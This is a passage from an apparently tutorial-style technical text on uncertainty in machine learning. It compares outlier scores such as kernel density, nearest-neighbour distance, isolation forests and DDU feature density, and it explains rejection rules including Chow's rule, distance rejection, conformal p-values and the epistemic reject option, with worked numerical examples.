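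An outlier score that uses every available variable can miss unusual queries, because variables unrelated to the label can mask the ones that affect it. Suppose there are 51 independent normal variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the label depends on only one of them. The 50 irrelevant variables contribute about 100 to the squared distance between two random inputs, with a standard deviation of 20. A query four standard deviations from the mean on the relevant variable adds only 16, which is less than that standard deviation. The builder can drop the irrelevant variables, or weight each variable by how fast the label changes along it, as the length scales of a Gaussian process do.

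Distance depends on the units of the variables, so a variable in millimetres dominates one in metres. The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the training data and to apply the same divisors to every query. The Mahalanobis distance also corrects for correlation, so two nearly identical variables don't count twice.

Some inputs have no score. In airborne scans of the Netherlands, 61% of the test points had too few neighbours within 25 centimetres to compute the shape descriptors, and Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair dropped them. A deployed system can't drop inputs, so its builder has to decide in advance whether to reject those that have no score.

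### Scores for tabular data

The common scores differ in the kind of data they suit and in what the builder has to supply.

| Score | Suits | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | A few variables, clusters of any shape | A bandwidth and a common scale |
| Gaussian mixture | Known classes or roughly elliptical clusters | The number of components, and more examples than variables in each |
| Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour | Large datasets, features from a network | A value for k and a meaningful distance |
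| Local outlier factor | Odd records among clusters of unequal density | A value for k and a meaningful distance |
| Isolation forest | Large tables with mixed units | The number of trees and the sample size for each |
| One-class support vector machine | Small datasets that need an explicit boundary | A kernel width and the share of training inputs to leave outside |
| Reconstruction error | Many strongly related variables | A compression model and its size |

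A *kernel density estimate* puts a small bump on every training input and averages the heights of the bumps at the query. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, built a score for materials data this way. They standardise the variables, use a bump that falls to zero at a fixed distance, and let a nearest-neighbour routine set that distance (the bandwidth). Their score is

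$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KDE}(x)}{\max_a \mathrm{KDE}(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over the training inputs. It is 0 at the densest training input and 1 wherever no bump reaches.

They prefer density to two simpler methods. One is to accept every query inside the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains the training inputs, but if those inputs lie on a circle, the hull includes the empty middle. The other is to use a plain distance, which may treat a query near one stray training input almost the same as a query near hundreds.

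The scale of $d$ is awkward when there are many variables. In ten dimensions, a standard normal density at a typical distance from its centre is only 0.7% of its peak, so an ordinary input would have $d = 0.993$ relative to that peak. Schultz and colleagues chose thresholds for 20 combinations of dataset and model, using individual errors to decide which inputs the rule should have accepted. Eighteen of those thresholds round to 1.00, and in seven cases the rule accepted almost every input. The logarithm of the density ranks inputs in the same order and spreads them out more usefully.

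A *Gaussian mixture* describes the training inputs as a weighted sum of normal distributions, and an input's score is its negative log density under the mixture. With $D$ variables, each component has $D$ means and $D(D+1)/2$ variances and covariances, or 119 numbers for the 14 shape descriptors. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair fitted one component per class, and some classes, such as bollards and trash cans, had only about as many examples as variables. They added 0.001 to every variance to keep the calculation stable. In such small classes, this constant can determine how quickly the density falls away from the centre.

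Their score uses the density under the best-fitting class and ignores how common the class is, because they wanted to measure unusual geometry. This makes it less suitable for measuring ignorance, since a class with 20 examples and a class with two million get the same score at their centres if their spreads are equal. Multiplying each class's density by its share of the training data makes the score reflect how common the class is.

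The *k-nearest-neighbour distance* is the radius $r_k(x)$ of the smallest ball around the query that contains $k$ reference inputs. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, use $k = 50$ and measure distance between standardised variables, or between the features of a network's next-to-last layer when the inputs are high-dimensional. They then rescale the radius:

$$s(x) = \frac{r_k(x) - q_{0.5}}{q_{0.9} - q_{0.5}},$$

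where $q_{0.5}$ and $q_{0.9}$ are the median and the 90th percentile of the radius among the reference inputs. The rescaled score is 0 at a typical input and 1 at an input more isolated than nine tenths of them. (When computing the radii of the reference inputs, the builder should exclude each input from its own neighbours. Otherwise those radii come out too small.) *Locus* uses the result to make an estimated bound on the model's loss more cautious where neighbours are far away.

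The raw radius is the only score in the table that keeps falling towards zero as data accumulate. With ten times as much data from the same source, it shrinks by a factor of 10 in one dimension and about 1.26 in ten dimensions. Rescaling removes this effect because the two percentiles shrink by the same factor. The rescaled score is easier to read, but it no longer reflects the size of the training set.

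The *local outlier factor* compares the density around a query with the density around the query's neighbours. A value near 1 means the two densities are about equal, and a larger value means the query is more isolated than its neighbours. The score is useful for finding a faulty record at the edge of a tight cluster, but it is a poor measure of ignorance. Suppose the training inputs in a plane are 0.1 apart in one region and 1 apart in another. A query in the middle of either region scores about 1, although the first region has a hundred times as many examples per unit of area.

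An *isolation forest* uses random cuts to separate a query from the training inputs. Each tree starts with a small random sample of those inputs, cuts it at a random point within the range of a randomly chosen variable, keeps the side where the query falls, and repeats until few or no other inputs remain there. Unusual inputs need fewer cuts, so a lower average number of cuts across the trees means a higher outlier score. The method needs no distance measure, and changing a variable's units doesn't change the score. But every cut lies within the range of the training data, so a query just above the largest training value of a variable gets the same score as one a thousand times further out, if their other values are the same.

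A *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around most of the training inputs and scores a query by which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away it is. Pires, Barandas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Knowledge Uncertainty Estimation for Open Set Recognition* that methods of this kind need retraining from scratch to add a new class, which is relatively demanding. Distance-based methods are easier to extend. If a classifier represents each class by the mean of its examples, adding a class only requires computing one more mean.

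*Reconstruction error* is the difference between an input and the version a model restores after compressing it to a few numbers. It should be large for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest such model is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, but it misses outliers that lie far out along those directions. If the training inputs lie near a diagonal line, for example, a query a hundred standard deviations away along that line has almost no reconstruction error. Adding the Mahalanobis distance within the retained directions to the score detects such a query.

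### Estimating density where data are few

Using density to measure uncertainty from sparse data is somewhat circular, because the score has to detect regions with few training inputs, and its density estimate there depends on those few inputs. If a fixed window contains $m$ training inputs on average, the count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m}$ across training sets, which is 10% of the mean when $m$ is 100 and 71% when $m$ is 2.

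Beyond the last training input, a kernel density estimate depends mostly on the bandwidth. For example, if there is one variable, the kernel is Gaussian, and the only training input close enough to affect the estimate is 3 units from the query, raising the bandwidth from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the estimated density by about 365,000. Both estimates are low enough to reject the query, so a rule that only ranks inputs may be unaffected. But a formula that uses the density itself, such as the variance in NUQ, can be badly wrong.

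A nearest-neighbour radius avoids part of the problem because the number of neighbours is fixed, so the density it implies has a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ everywhere, or 14% for $k = 50$. In a sparse region, though, the 50 neighbours may be so far away that the estimate averages over a wide area and is a poor measure of the density near the query.

Reducing the number of variables makes neighbours closer. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which concerns simulations of atoms, applies principal component analysis to the descriptors before estimating density from the nearest neighbours. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of the same field, describes an adaptive nearest-neighbour density by Zeni and colleagues that correlates with the predictive models' errors. The density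 also closely matches how much models trained on different parts of the data disagree. This match is useful support for the density as a measure of uncertainty, because the density is computed without labels, while the disagreement reflects how much the labels constrain the predictions.

### Applicability domains

Chemists call the region where a model's predictions are reliable its *applicability domain*. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which describes a software library for molecules, lists 11 ways to estimate this region, including boxes around the training data, convex hulls, nearest-neighbour distances and *leverage*. For a linear model with an intercept, leverage equals the factor $(1+d^2)/n$ from the straight-line formula.

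*Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* uses leverage to define the domain of a model that predicts how easily compounds pass from the blood into the brain. With 40 descriptors and 740 training compounds, the threshold is 0.166, three times the average leverage. The root-mean-square error was 0.435 log units for the 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for the 13 outside. But only nine of the 13 were outside because of their leverage. The other four were excluded because the model's error on them was large, which partly guarantees a higher error outside the domain. Nobody would know those errors when deciding whether to accept a prediction.

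Checking how errors change with distance is more informative. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) predicted 11 kinds of toxicity. They assigned whole clusters of related molecules to either the training or the test data, so that test molecules were not near-copies of training ones. AUROC (the probability that the model ranks a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one) averaged 0.83 over the 11 kinds. The more similar the test molecules were to the training data, the better the model distinguished toxic from harmless ones, and the more reliable its predicted probabilities were.

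*A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* found no such trend for PFAS, a large family of industrial chemicals. It measures similarity as the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number that occur in either, and averages this over the five nearest training compounds. AUROC was 0.737, 0.724, 0.730 and 0.759 for the four quarters of the test compounds, ordered from least to most similar to the training compounds.

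The result may be flat because the test covered too narrow a range. The evaluation had already separated related compounds, and the median test compound had a similarity of only about 0.45. More than half of the 20,793 untested PFAS that the model might have to handle have a similarity below 0.3. The benchmark contained few compounds with similarities that low, so the flat result gives little reason to trust the model on these PFAS.

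Sometimes rejecting even most of the molecules reduces the error only slightly. In *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*, discarding the three quarters of molecules least similar to the training data lowered the root-mean-square error only from 0.67 to 0.60.

Distance predicts average error better than it predicts individual errors, because an individual error is partly due to chance. Schultz and colleagues tested whether their distance score could identify which predictions were more accurate than always guessing the mean. For a random forest on steel-strength data, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for an uninformative score. When they grouped inputs into bands of similar distance and compared the bands' average errors, the area was 1.00. They acknowledge that using the score to form the bands could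 slightly favour the score.

A model's own error bars can also become less reliable with distance. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applies the density score of Schultz and colleagues to a search for materials from which electrons are unusually easy or hard to remove. Both the predictions and the reported uncertainties became less accurate further from the training data. In such a case, the outlier score helps even when the model reports an uncertainty, because it indicates where that uncertainty is less trustworthy.

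### Feature density in neural networks

For images, sound and text, builders usually compute the score from the features of a trained network. The network then determines which inputs lie close together, and its training may not have required it to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.

Suppose inputs have two variables, the training labels depend only on the first, and the network learns to ignore the second. A query with an ordinary first value and a second value far outside the training range then gets the same features as an ordinary input. This is *feature collapse*, in which a network maps out-of-distribution inputs to regions of feature space that familiar inputs occupy. It is harmless if the second variable is irrelevant everywhere, but the training data can show only that it is irrelevant over the range they cover.

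Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proposed a simple method, DDU, that discourages collapse and then measures density:

1. Train an ordinary classifier that has residual connections, and apply spectral normalisation to it during training.
2. Pass the training set through the finished network once and collect the feature vector $z$ of each example from the last convolutional layer.
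3. For each class $y$, compute the mean and covariance of its feature vectors. These define a normal density $q(z \mid y)$. Also record the class's share of the training data, $q(y)$.
4. For a new input, compute $q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,q(z \mid y)$. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
5. If the density is high, compute the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. This measures aleatoric uncertainty. If the density is low, disregard the entropy.

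DDU fits the densities without out-of-distribution examples. The normal distributions could also supply class probabilities, but DDU takes those from the classifier. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the density model that best fits the features does not necessarily give the best class probabilities. In a synthetic example with 4% wrong labels, a mixture fitted to the features assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to an ambiguous point.

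To discourage collapse, the network should approximately satisfy a constraint with two sides:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $f$ computes the features, $d_I$ is the distance between inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

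*Spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer can stretch distances by rescaling its weights according to the largest stretch they can produce. This gives only the upper bound, and the lower bound comes from *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, with $c$ below 1, the block multiplies them by between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.5$, four blocks are guaranteed to keep at least 6% of the original distance, and ten blocks at least 0.1%. Many networks also have layers that reduce the size of the representation, so the lower bound can't hold for every pair of inputs.

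Images pose a further difficulty because the constraint refers to distances between inputs. If $d_I$ compares pixels, nearby images need not share a label, as in Ruff and colleagues' white cat example. Preserving pixel distances prevents collapse but does not make the distances more meaningful, so the classifier's training has to do that.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested the method on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ambiguous ones added, such as a shape that could be either of two digits. They used Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, as out-of-distribution inputs. The entropy of the output probabilities was high for ambiguous digits and low for clear ones, but for clothes it could take any value. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, feature density separated the clothes from the digits. It did not separate the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, which is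 correct because both kinds were in the training data. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, the densities of clothes and digits overlapped.

They also used each score to choose which digits to label next, which tests more directly whether the score detects missing knowledge. In a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples. Choosing by the entropy of the output probabilities never got past about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits whose labels did little to improve the network.

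In the original out-of-distribution test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) had to identify house numbers from the SVHN dataset as unfamiliar. DDU's AUROC was 0.9786, compared with 0.9444 for the entropy of a single network's output and 0.9773 for an ensemble of five networks. The difference between DDU and the ensemble is smaller than the stated margins of error, so DDU's practical advantage was that it required less computation. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be hard for ImageNet classifiers, DDU with a ResNet-50 reached only 0.59, which was still higher than entropy's 0.51.

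On large problems, DDU may have too few examples per class to estimate each class's covariance matrix well. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, but ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so each matrix has directions with no measured variance. The density along those directions depends on whatever correction the builder adds. This may partly explain why DDU did so much worse than NUQ on ImageNet.

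In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate DDU and two related methods among the best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, given how little compute they need. But using feature density does not guarantee a good result. PostNet also uses it, and was among the worst methods at detecting images from very different datasets in the 2026 ImageNet tests of *probly*. In the same tests, an ensemble clearly beat a single ordinary network.

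Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested spectral normalisation on regression problems for which they could compute the expected regret. For four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation between the estimates and expected regret by 0.10 to 0.11. Networks with spectral normalisation also preserved distances much better. Strong weight decay, a general way of keeping weights small, produced at most half the gain in correlation, so ordinary regularisation does not explain all of it.

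Ensembles and dropout gained nothing in the same experiment. Their uncertainty comes from disagreement between several predictions, so it depends less on whether one network keeps inputs apart. For two of the four methods that benefited, the gain grew with network depth, although no network had more than four residual blocks. The experiment supports the reasoning behind DDU, but it does not show how much DDU itself gains because it did not include DDU or any classification problems.

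### Adding a score to a finished network

Spectral normalisation must be applied during training, and a builder who receives a finished network may be unable to retrain it. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) started with a trained robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They left the network unchanged and computed the variance of a Gaussian process on its features, using the robot's training demonstrations as the training inputs. The variance formula contains no labels, so fitting it took one pass over the demonstrations and one matrix factorisation.

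One version of their score reduces 2,888 features to 512 principal components and rescales them so that every direction has a similar variance. Because a covariance matrix estimated from limited data is unreliable, they blend it with a multiple of the identity matrix. To set the length scale, they also use the data. They find the distance from each training observation to its $\sqrt{N}$-th nearest neighbour, where $N$ is the number of observations, and choose the length scale so that the kernel equals 0.5 at the median of these distances. The length scale is then about 0.85 times that median. This default is convenient, but it depends only on how the inputs are spaced, not on how fast the correct movement changes between them.

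On simulated household tasks, the scores ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as the disagreement between two separately trained controllers did, and were up to about 50 times faster to compute. The features may still have collapsed for some unfamiliar inputs, since nothing in the controller's training prevented it.

Keller and colleagues also computed separate scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's position, using features from before the network combines them. A high score then indicates which part of the input is unfamiliar. However, these scores can all be low when the scene and the instruction are each familiar but never appeared together in the demonstrations. Detecting such a combination requires features from a later layer, after the network has combined its inputs.

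## Turning the score into a rule for rejecting inputs

An outlier score only ranks inputs. To accept some and reject others, a builder also has to choose and justify a threshold. The oldest rejection rule sets its threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of a rejection. It doesn't use an outlier score, so it can fail to reject inputs for which training data are sparse.

### Chow's rule

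Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and gave a weight to each outcome: a correct reading, an error and a rejection. The form of the rule that most researchers use today comes from a second paper by Chow, published in 1970. It compares two numbers at each input. Predicting has an expected loss $r(x)$ and rejecting has a fixed cost $\varepsilon$, so the model should reject whenever $r(x) > \varepsilon$. If an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing, the expected loss of naming the likeliest class is one minus its probability. The model then rejects when

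$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a wrong label costs a company 100 euros and having an employee check a rejected input costs 5. Rejection then costs 0.05 times as much as an error, so the model should answer only when the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.95. With $M$ classes, the most likely one always has a probability of at least $1/M$, so the model never rejects an input if the relative cost of rejection is above $1 - 1/M$. For two classes this limit is 0.5, which is the expected loss from guessing at random.

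Because the rule picks the smaller loss at every input, no other rule has a lower average loss, provided that $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability. Chow assumed the statistics of the noise were known. A builder usually has to use the classifier's own estimates, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help when the estimates are less reliable for some classes than for others, but sparse data make the estimates unreliable in particular regions, and a single class may have both dense and empty regions.

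*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) shows how badly the estimates can fail there. It describes two standard classifiers trained on two measurements of iris flowers from three species. Both drew sensible boundaries between the groups of flowers. Away from the training data, one classifier assigned almost the whole plane to a single species, while the other divided it with an endless strip. Both gave their predictions probabilities close to 1, so Chow's rule would accept both predictions even at points where they contradict each other.

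Averaging over the plausible relations removes much of this false confidence. In the cell model with a uniform prior, red has a probability of 0.5 in an empty cell. At a rejection cost of 0.1, the model needs eight labels before it predicts red, even if every label in the cell is red. Chow's rule therefore responds to missing data when applied to averaged probabilities. But because it depends only on total expected loss, it still treats an empty cell like an evenly mixed one.

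### Distance rejection

Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson with being the first to add a threshold on density, in a 1993 paper. Under *distance rejection*, the model withholds its prediction when

$$f(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,p(x \mid y) < C_D,$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$, $p(x \mid y)$ is the density of its inputs and $C_D$ is the threshold.

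Class probabilities cannot show that an input is far from every class, because they have to sum to one and so cannot all be low. One alternative that Le Capitaine and Frélicot describe gives each class a label $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the query to the centre of the class. A query 10 units from the red centre and 20 from the black one gets labels of 0.0099 and 0.0025, which become 0.80 and 0.20 when divided by their sum. At distances of 100 and 200, the labels fall to 0.0001 and 0.000025, which shows that the query is farther from both classes, but dividing them by their sum still gives 0.80 and 0.20.

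Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, applied both thresholds to catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Their training data came from two converters, one fresh and one aged until it just reached the emission limit. Ageing a converter takes long runs on an engine bench, so they had no examples of the stages in between. They set the cost of ambiguity rejection to 0.3, so the model assigns a state only if that state's probability is above 0.7, and they set $C_D$ to 0.02.

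A half-aged converter falls in the gap between the two groups. Plain distance rejection does not distinguish it from a converter far worse than the limit, although an engineer knows that a half-aged converter is still legal. Boatas and colleagues therefore marked out one area between the groups and another beyond the aged group, and gave rejections in each area their own label. This makes a rejection more informative without new data, but they warn that such areas are hard to draw with many variables.

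The simplest way to combine two thresholds is to reject any input that fails either test. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the order of the tests matters if the model also has to report why it rejected an input, because an input can be both unfamiliar and close to a class boundary. Testing the density first makes sense, since class probabilities mean little where the model has no data.

The value 0.02 has no meaning outside that one set of measurements. If someone recorded one of the variables in millivolts instead of volts, every density would fall by a factor of 1,000. A builder needs a way to choose the threshold that does not depend on units.

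### Thresholds from held-out scores

The simplest way to set a threshold is to hold out some inputs from the same source as the training data, compute their scores, and take a high quantile. These inputs must not be used to fit the score. A density model fits its training inputs more closely than new ones, so a threshold based on training scores would reject too many new inputs from the same source.

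Suppose there are 99 held-out scores and the threshold is the 95th smallest. On average, 5% of new inputs from the same source will score above it. The actual share depends on which inputs were in the held-out sample, and its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 scores and 0.2 with 9,999.

Hendrickx and colleagues also require that the score be able to rise above its highest value in the training data. Otherwise, the threshold will reject either some training inputs or nothing at all. An isolation forest can fail this requirement because all its cuts lie within the range of the training data.

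A *conformal p-value* puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes from conformal prediction, a group of methods that rank a new example among held-out ones, the *calibration set*. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give the formula for an input paired with a possible label. For an outlier score $s$, which needs no label, it becomes

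$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) is devoted to this use of the method.

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the query's, then $p = (1+3)/(99+1) = 0.04$. A model rejects this query if its rule is to reject at $p \le 0.05$, but accepts it if the rule is $p \le 0.01$. The 1 in the numerator counts the query itself. If the query comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 4% chance of being among the top four.

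Rejecting at $p \le 0.05$ therefore rejects at most 5% of familiar inputs, on average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration scores, this is the same as rejecting any input that scores above the 95th smallest. The p-value is still useful because it has the same meaning whichever outlier score is used, and it makes it clear when the calibration set is too small. With ten calibration scores, $p$ can't fall below $1/11$, or about 0.09, so a limit of 0.05 would never reject anything.

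This guarantee holds even if the score does not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A random number generator used as an outlier score would also reject about 5% of familiar inputs, along with about 5% of all others. The guarantee also does not cover the model's errors. If a builder shuffled all the training labels and retrained the classifier, its predictions would be useless, but a score computed from the raw inputs would stay the same, as would the threshold, the p-values and the list of rejected inputs. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that the prediction is right or that the input is familiar.

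### Thresholds from costs

A threshold based on costs does depend on errors. The builder needs held-out inputs with labels, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the outlier score and the loss of the prediction for each held-out input.
2. Group the inputs into bands of similar score.
3. Estimate the average loss in each band.
4. Put the threshold where the average loss rises above the cost of rejecting.

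If the error rates in three score bands are 1%, 3% and 8%, and rejecting an input is 5% as bad as making an error, the threshold should go between the second and third bands. When the estimates are right and the error rate rises with the score, this threshold gives the lowest average loss, counting both errors and rejections, of any threshold on that score. It does not limit the share of inputs rejected, so if the model is poor everywhere, the rule may reject every input.

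The estimated error rate is least reliable in the highest score band, which usually has the fewest labelled inputs. One error among ten inputs gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 45%, which is too wide to tell whether the error rate exceeds the 5% above which rejection is worthwhile. The estimate also applies only to inputs from the same source as the held-out inputs. Errors on inputs from elsewhere may be much more frequent at the same score.

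Some builders have a limit on the error rate or rejection rate instead of a cost for each error and rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues describe rules that maximise coverage while keeping the error rate below a given level, and others that maximise performance at a given rejection rate. These rules, too, need labelled data to estimate the errors.

### The epistemic reject option

Average loss includes noise, so a threshold based on it may reject inputs about which the model has nothing left to learn. The *epistemic reject option* of Franc and Paplham compares the cost of rejecting with the regret instead. Let $\theta$ stand for the true relation and $h(x,\theta)$ for the best prediction available to someone who knows it. For a decision $d$ and a label $y$, the loss is

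$$\ell^{\delta} = \begin{cases} \ell(d, y) - \ell(h(x,\theta), y) & \text{if the model predicts } d, \\ \delta & \text{if it rejects.} \end{cases}$$

Franc and Paplham prove that the rule with the lowest expected loss of this kind makes the same predictions as an ordinary Bayesian learner and rejects an input when its expected regret $E(x)$ is above $\delta$. The subtracted term does not depend on the prediction, so the prediction that minimises the ordinary expected loss also minimises the new one. With that prediction, accepting an input adds $E(x)$ to the expected loss and rejecting it adds $\delta$, so the best rule chooses whichever is smaller.

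Whether the rejection rule should use regret depends on what happens to a rejected input. The expected loss from predicting is $A + E$, where $A$ is the unavoidable part and $E$ is the regret. Suppose a rejected input goes to an expert who knows the true relation but faces the same noise, for a fee of $\delta$. The expected loss plus the fee is then $A + \delta$, so rejecting is better only if $E > \delta$. If a rejected input instead goes to a laboratory test that reveals the label for a fee of $\varepsilon$, rejecting is better only if $A + E > \varepsilon$, which calls for a threshold on total uncertainty.

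The two thresholds accept very different inputs in a straight-line example from Franc and Paplham, who set the cost of rejection to 2 for the rule based on total uncertainty. The noise variance alone is above 2 at every input greater than about −1.1, so this rule rejects all of those inputs, however many training examples there are. The rejected inputs make up about 87% of the input distribution and include its centre, where training data are most plentiful.

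For the rule based on regret, they set the cost to 1. Suppose that five of the ten examples are at −1 and five at 1, and that the prior is flat. At 0, the noise variance is 2.66 and the variance of the fitted mean is 0.27, for a total of 2.93. A threshold of 2 on the total rejects this input, but a threshold of 1 on the regret accepts it, along with all other inputs between about −1.9 and 1.4. At −6, the noise variance is 0.26 and the variance of the fitted mean is about 9, so both rules reject the input.

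The prediction at 0 can be far from the label even when the input is accepted. The labels there have a standard deviation of 1.6 around their mean, so the model will often miss by that much, as would anyone who knew the true line. In simulations with cubic curves, Franc and Paplham found that the two rules performed almost identically on small training sets, where ignorance made up most of the total uncertainty, and differed more as the sets grew.

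When a formula links the outlier score to the regret, the cost $\delta$ translates directly into a threshold on the score. For a straight line with equal noise, the expected regret is $\sigma^2(1+d^2)/n$, where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The model should therefore accept an input if

$$d^2 \le \frac{n\delta}{\sigma^2} - 1.$$

With a noise variance of 1 and $\delta = 0.5$, the limit on $d$ is 2 for ten examples and 7 for a hundred. If there is one normally distributed input variable, a quantile threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs stays at about 2 standard deviations from the mean, whatever the size of the training set. The two thresholds nearly agree at ten examples, but at a hundred the quantile threshold still rejects 5% of familiar inputs, although the regret is below $\delta$ for practically all of them.

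### Limits on both risk and regret

A builder may want to limit the total loss and the regret at the same time. Paplhám and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage whose average risk on accepted inputs is at most $r$ and whose average regret is at most $\gamma$. They prove that the best rule accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau,$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. At $\lambda = 1/2$ this is a threshold on total uncertainty, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the epistemic reject option.

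The weight $\lambda$ lies between 1/2 and 1 because both budgets count ignorance, $E$, while only the risk budget counts noise, $A$. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the Lagrange multipliers, which are the penalties on exceeding the risk and regret budgets. Risk is $A + E$ and regret is $E$, so accepting an input incurs a penalty of $\mu(A+E) + \nu E$. The weight on $E$ is therefore $\mu + \nu$, which is never less than the weight on $A$, $\mu$. Rescaling the two weights to sum to one gives $\lambda = (\mu+\nu)/(2\mu+\nu)$ as the weight on $E$. This equals 1/2 when the regret budget isn't fully used, since $\nu$ is then zero, and 1 when only the regret budget constrains the rule, since $\mu$ is then zero.

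An ambiguous input might have $A = 0.30$ and $E = 0.02$, while an unfamiliar one might have $A = 0.02$ and $E = 0.20$.

| $\lambda$ | Score of the ambiguous input | Score of the unfamiliar input | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.110 | Ambiguous |
| 0.6 | 0.132 | 0.128 | Ambiguous |
| 0.7 | 0.104 | 0.146 | Unfamiliar |
| 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.200 | Unfamiliar |

The order reverses at $\lambda = 0.28/0.46$, or about 0.61, where the penalty on regret is a little over half the penalty on risk. The two budgets and the way noise and ignorance are distributed over the inputs determine $\lambda$, so the builder does not choose it directly.

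The theorem concerns the true values of $A$ and $E$. A method that estimates them badly, or whose two estimates mostly rise and fall together, may gain little from weighting them. The theorem also doesn't justify the common shortcut of adding a density score to a classifier's entropy with a hand-picked weight, because a negative log density isn't in units of loss.

### Sets of labels

A model can also signal why it is unsure through the number of labels it returns. Hechtlinger and colleagues let a classifier answer with a set, as follows:

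1. Split the training examples of each class $y$ into two parts.
2. Fit a density $\hat p(x \mid y)$ to one part.
3. Compute this density for the other part, and choose a threshold $\hat t_y$ that a share $1-\alpha$ of those examples reach.
4. For a new input, return every class whose density is at least its threshold.

The set is empty when the input does not resemble any class, and it contains several labels when the input resembles more than one. Suppose both thresholds are 0.02. Where the red and black clouds overlap, the two densities might be 0.1 each, so the set contains both colours. Far from both clouds, the densities might be $10^{-6}$ for red and $10^{-9}$ for black, so the set is empty. If the classes are equally common, an ordinary classifier based on the same densities would give red a probability of 0.999 at that distant point.

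Sets built from class probabilities are empty for the wrong inputs. If three classes each have a probability of 1/3 and a label needs at least 0.4 to enter the set, the set is empty when it should contain all three labels. The distant point, which has a probability of 0.999 for one class, gets a single label instead of an empty set. An empty set therefore indicates ignorance only if the score used to build it measures how different the input is from a class.

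Since each class has its own density and threshold, the builder can add or remove a class without retraining the rest, or choose a different $\alpha$ for each. For inputs from the training source, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. An empty set is a miss that counts toward the allowed error rate $\alpha$, so some familiar inputs will get empty sets. When Hechtlinger and colleagues lowered the target probability to 50% on ImageNet, about a quarter of the images got an empty set.

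Hechtlinger and colleagues state the guarantee for every sample size, but it can fail for small classes because their threshold lacks the extra 1 in the conformal formula. With ten held-out examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold equals the lowest of the ten densities, and a new example of the class falls below it about 9% of the time. Adding the 1 restores the guarantee, but a class with fewer than 19 held-out examples can then never have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so its label appears in every set. Since no set is ever empty, a single class this small prevents the model from rejecting any input as novel.

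With only two classes, a set can have no labels, one or two. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as novelty rejection and a set with two labels as ambiguity rejection, and they accept only single labels. They also derive the error rate among those accepted answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of sets that miss the true label. Empty sets always miss it and sets with both labels never do, so the errors among single labels make up the rest:

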